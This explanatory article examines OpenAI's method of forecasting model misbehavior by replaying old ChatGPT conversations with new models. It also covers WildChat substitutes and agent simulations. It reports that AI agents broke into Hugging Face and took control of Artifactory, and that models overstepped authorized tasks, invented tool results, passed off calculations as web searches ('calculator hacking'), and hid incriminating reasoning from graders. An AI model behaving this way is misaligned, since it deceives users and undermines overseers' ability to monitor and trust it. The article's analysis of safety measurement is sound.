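Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's August report included many details, but Forlini noted that it left out the instructions researchers had given the agents.

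In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. In June, OpenAI had released Sol with a warning after finding that it overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor. OpenAI may have raised its standards since then, or GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than Sol. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to tell. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

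By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

Robinson's view deserves attention because OpenAI publishes many of its assurances in safety reports, although it is one former employee's judgment of a large company. OpenAI's reply is consistent with its two-week pause in training after the break-in. But earlier, after finding on July 5 that agents had taken control of Artifactory, it resumed its hacking tests in two days.

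## OpenAI's forecasts of how often its models would misbehave

Less than a month before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In it, the company forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior by its models in ChatGPT and compared them with the rates after release.

Most of the forecasts were roughly the right size. But OpenAI finalized its forecasts before seeing the outcome for only one model, GPT-5.4, and overall those forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

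### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. They keep each conversation up to the model's last reply and delete that reply.
3. The new model writes a reply of its own.
4. An AI grader checks the new replies for each kind of misbehavior, and the share that it flags becomes the forecast.
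5. After release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

They also have an AI system search the simulated replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.

With this method, testers don't have to guess what users will ask. The new model is also unlikely to identify the simulated conversations as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it identified conventional tests almost every time.

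The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

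The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in a public archive before the model's release in March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, a day before they looked at the outcomes. OpenAI therefore did not have the revised forecasts when it released the model.

### How close the forecasts came

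OpenAI measures the error in each forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 bad replies in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7. OpenAI warns that its worst errors can be roughly ten times larger than usual.

The revised forecasts for GPT-5.4 included both very good and very poor ones. These are some of them, per 100,000 replies:

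| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
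| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's most successful forecast was the one for tool results, because the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The last forecast in the table was too low by a factor of about 21.

To measure how much of the error came from the simulation itself, the researchers had a released model rewrite replies in its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates. They found that the simulation's unrealistic setup caused much of the error, especially in the worst forecasts, and that changes in what users asked mattered less. OpenAI considers this good news because it can improve the setup more easily than it can predict its users.

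Even a perfect simulation would sometimes give wrong forecasts, because the real rates change over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next.

### What OpenAI said when it released GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included some early forecasts, including an estimate that 99.9534% of the model's replies would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 63. If OpenAI counted harassment the same way throughout, this forecast was closer than the revised one of 36.5.

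The company also concluded from its estimates that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". It did not define "very significant". Five of the 20 behaviors, including hateful content and encouraging emotional reliance, were more than twice as common as they had been with GPT-5.2. All five remained rare, and the most common appeared in about one reply in 480. Readers could judge the assurance right or wrong depending on whether they give more weight to the relative or the absolute change.

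### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

The easiest way to forecast a new model's rate of misbehavior is to use the old model's rate. For GPT-5.4, this forecast had a median error of about 1.5, almost the same as the simulation's. The simulation was closer for 11 behaviors, and the old rate was closer for nine, including harassment, self-harm and emotional reliance.

The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat the old rates across all 20 behaviors. They scored each forecast with

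loss = −[*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the forecast rate, *r* is the actual rate and a lower loss is better. The formula heavily penalizes a forecast close to zero if the behavior then happens fairly often. On average the simulation did slightly worse than the old rates, and the statistical test gave no support to the researchers' prediction (p = 0.66).

Common behaviors dominate this score, so large gains and losses don't show in the average. The simulation gained a lot on tool results but lost more on untrue statements and on calculations passed off as searches.

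Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 behaviors in three models, the study's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline of old rates.

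In its announcement, OpenAI emphasized behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It found that the simulation predicted these substantially better than assuming no change did. This comparison favors the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviors chosen because they changed, and nobody can know before release which behaviors those will be.

However, a company most needs to know about changes, and a forecast that repeats the old rate can't predict them. Ten of GPT-5.4's rates differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of 1.5 or more. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for eight of them, but missed the increases in emotional reliance and in calculations passed off as searches.

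### Compared with difficult prompts

OpenAI's system cards usually report how models handle prompts chosen because earlier models answered them badly. The researchers had to convert failure rates on these prompts into forecasts of failure rates in ordinary use. For each behavior, they used data from three earlier models to fit a line relating the logarithms of the two rates. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's failure rate in ordinary use.

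The simulation gave more accurate forecasts than the difficult prompts for six of the nine behaviors that both methods covered. The difficult prompts were more accurate for harassment, self-harm and violence. One of their largest errors was on help with non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4's perfect score on those prompts gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation's forecast was 12.0.

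Most publicity for the study concerned its predictions of whether rates would rise or fall. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that when rates shifted significantly, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. That is 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, and only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4.

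Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. Every model in the comparison had a perfect score on the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. With extremism excluded, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. When small changes are also counted, each method was right on seven of GPT-5.4's nine rates.

The researchers also found an error in their calculations for the difficult prompts after seeing the outcomes. Correcting it weakened the evidence that the simulation beats those prompts, from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, and they no longer describe the result as confirming their prediction. They corrected a mistyped rate too, which had made the old-rate baseline look worse than it was. Both corrections hurt their case, which is some reason to trust the rest of their reporting.

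Difficult prompts are useful even when they produce poor forecasts, because they can show how a model responds to a dangerous request that almost no one makes. A sample of ordinary conversations would probably miss such a request.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and considers it a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task. It was the only significant new kind of misbehavior the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

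OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, and its automated search found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the behavior before release. The GPT-5 conversations did not need to contain any calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 introduced it in its own replies.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. The simulation then greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing, forecasting a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. A likely reason is that calculator hacking depends on a tool, and the simulation did not yet faithfully reproduce the software around the model.

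In July, OpenAI reported no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had changed the simulation considerably by then, but its earlier underestimate is still a reason to wait for figures from real use before concluding that the behavior is gone.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also searched real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehavior. They assumed their search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If that assumption holds, any new kind of misbehavior was probably rarer than about 3 in 100,000. Nobody has tested the assumption on a range of unfamiliar behaviors.

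### Public conversations from WildChat

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's study because its users' conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

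Sheahan and Carroll, who worked on the original study, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. They compared the rates of misbehavior with their best estimates from real use. The forecasts were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still informative. In the main study's comparison of three models, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking at a similar rate in the WildChat test and in real use.

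This worked better than one might expect, given that the conversations were two to three years old and many were trivial. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished work, with raw errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that difference, since 95% of all the forecasts were within a factor of about 11.

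Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked those 11 in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because WildChat results indicate something about how models behave when the stakes are high, which Petri is meant to test, or because both rankings depend mostly on ordinary faults such as making things up.

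The paper acknowledges that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models, which it calls "marking its own homework". The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

### Simulating agents

A chatbot's next reply is fairly easy to simulate. An agent is harder to simulate because it may take hundreds of steps, each depending on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

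OpenAI uses a second AI model to simulate the tools' responses. To make these realistic, it gives that model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had all the extra information, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

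This shows that the simulation looks real to an AI judge, but not that it predicts behavior correctly. OpenAI has offered some evidence about its predictions. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored employees' actual use. It didn't give the rates from actual use alongside that statement.

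The sessions came from ordinary coding work. They did not include hundreds of agents sharing a message board during a hacking test, so a good forecast for Sol would have been little help in predicting the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who checks the forecasts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post by the study's researchers, argues that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has found this hard to do consistently. In April 2026, it published forecasts for its next model in the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, warning that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it said it could not fairly check those forecasts. It promised to make such checks a priority.

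OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models with the same setup, the only categories of prohibited content that differed significantly were sexual content and mental health. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment.

OpenAI also holds the conversations, writes the definitions and runs the graders that produce both the predicted and observed rates. If a grader overlooks some form of deception in the simulation and again in real use, the two rates will match and the forecast will look accurate. Registering forecasts in advance prevents the researchers from adjusting them to fit the results, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that affects both rates.

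Graders may also find deception harder to detect in newer models. For many categories, they read the model's private reasoning, which can show that a false statement was deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also warns that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The improvement is probably real, because the model also did better on other alignment tests, but some of the drop in flags could come from graders seeing less evidence of misbehavior.

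No outside group appears to have replicated the study, and it has drawn little public criticism. In his post *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the ChatGPT results in that model's system card as "fully mundane alignment concerns on ordinary prompts". That description fits most of the categories, though mundane failures are also the ones most users are likely to encounter.

### What the forecasts never covered

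OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that sends ten million replies a day, a fault that occurs once in 200,000 replies would still appear about 50 times daily. Even if a sample of 200,000 replies contained no faults, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 67,000, by the rule of three. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe dangers.

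Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities the old model lacked. A new tool or a much more capable model could attract requests unlike any in the sample. The study compared successive models in one series over about seven months, so users' habits had limited time to change.

The ChatGPT forecasts left out people who don't let OpenAI use their data, and businesses that use the models through their own software. The later forecasts for GPT-5.6 also excluded conversations with images or other media and covered only the largest of the three models.

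Each simulation produces only the next reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. This can hide problems that develop over many turns with the new model. That might help explain why the forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the real rate, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates in early experiments.

The 20 categories did not include sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. The method should work well for sycophancy, because the flattery was common enough for users to notice within days and often showed in a single reply. OpenAI would only need to add a grader and publish the forecast before release.
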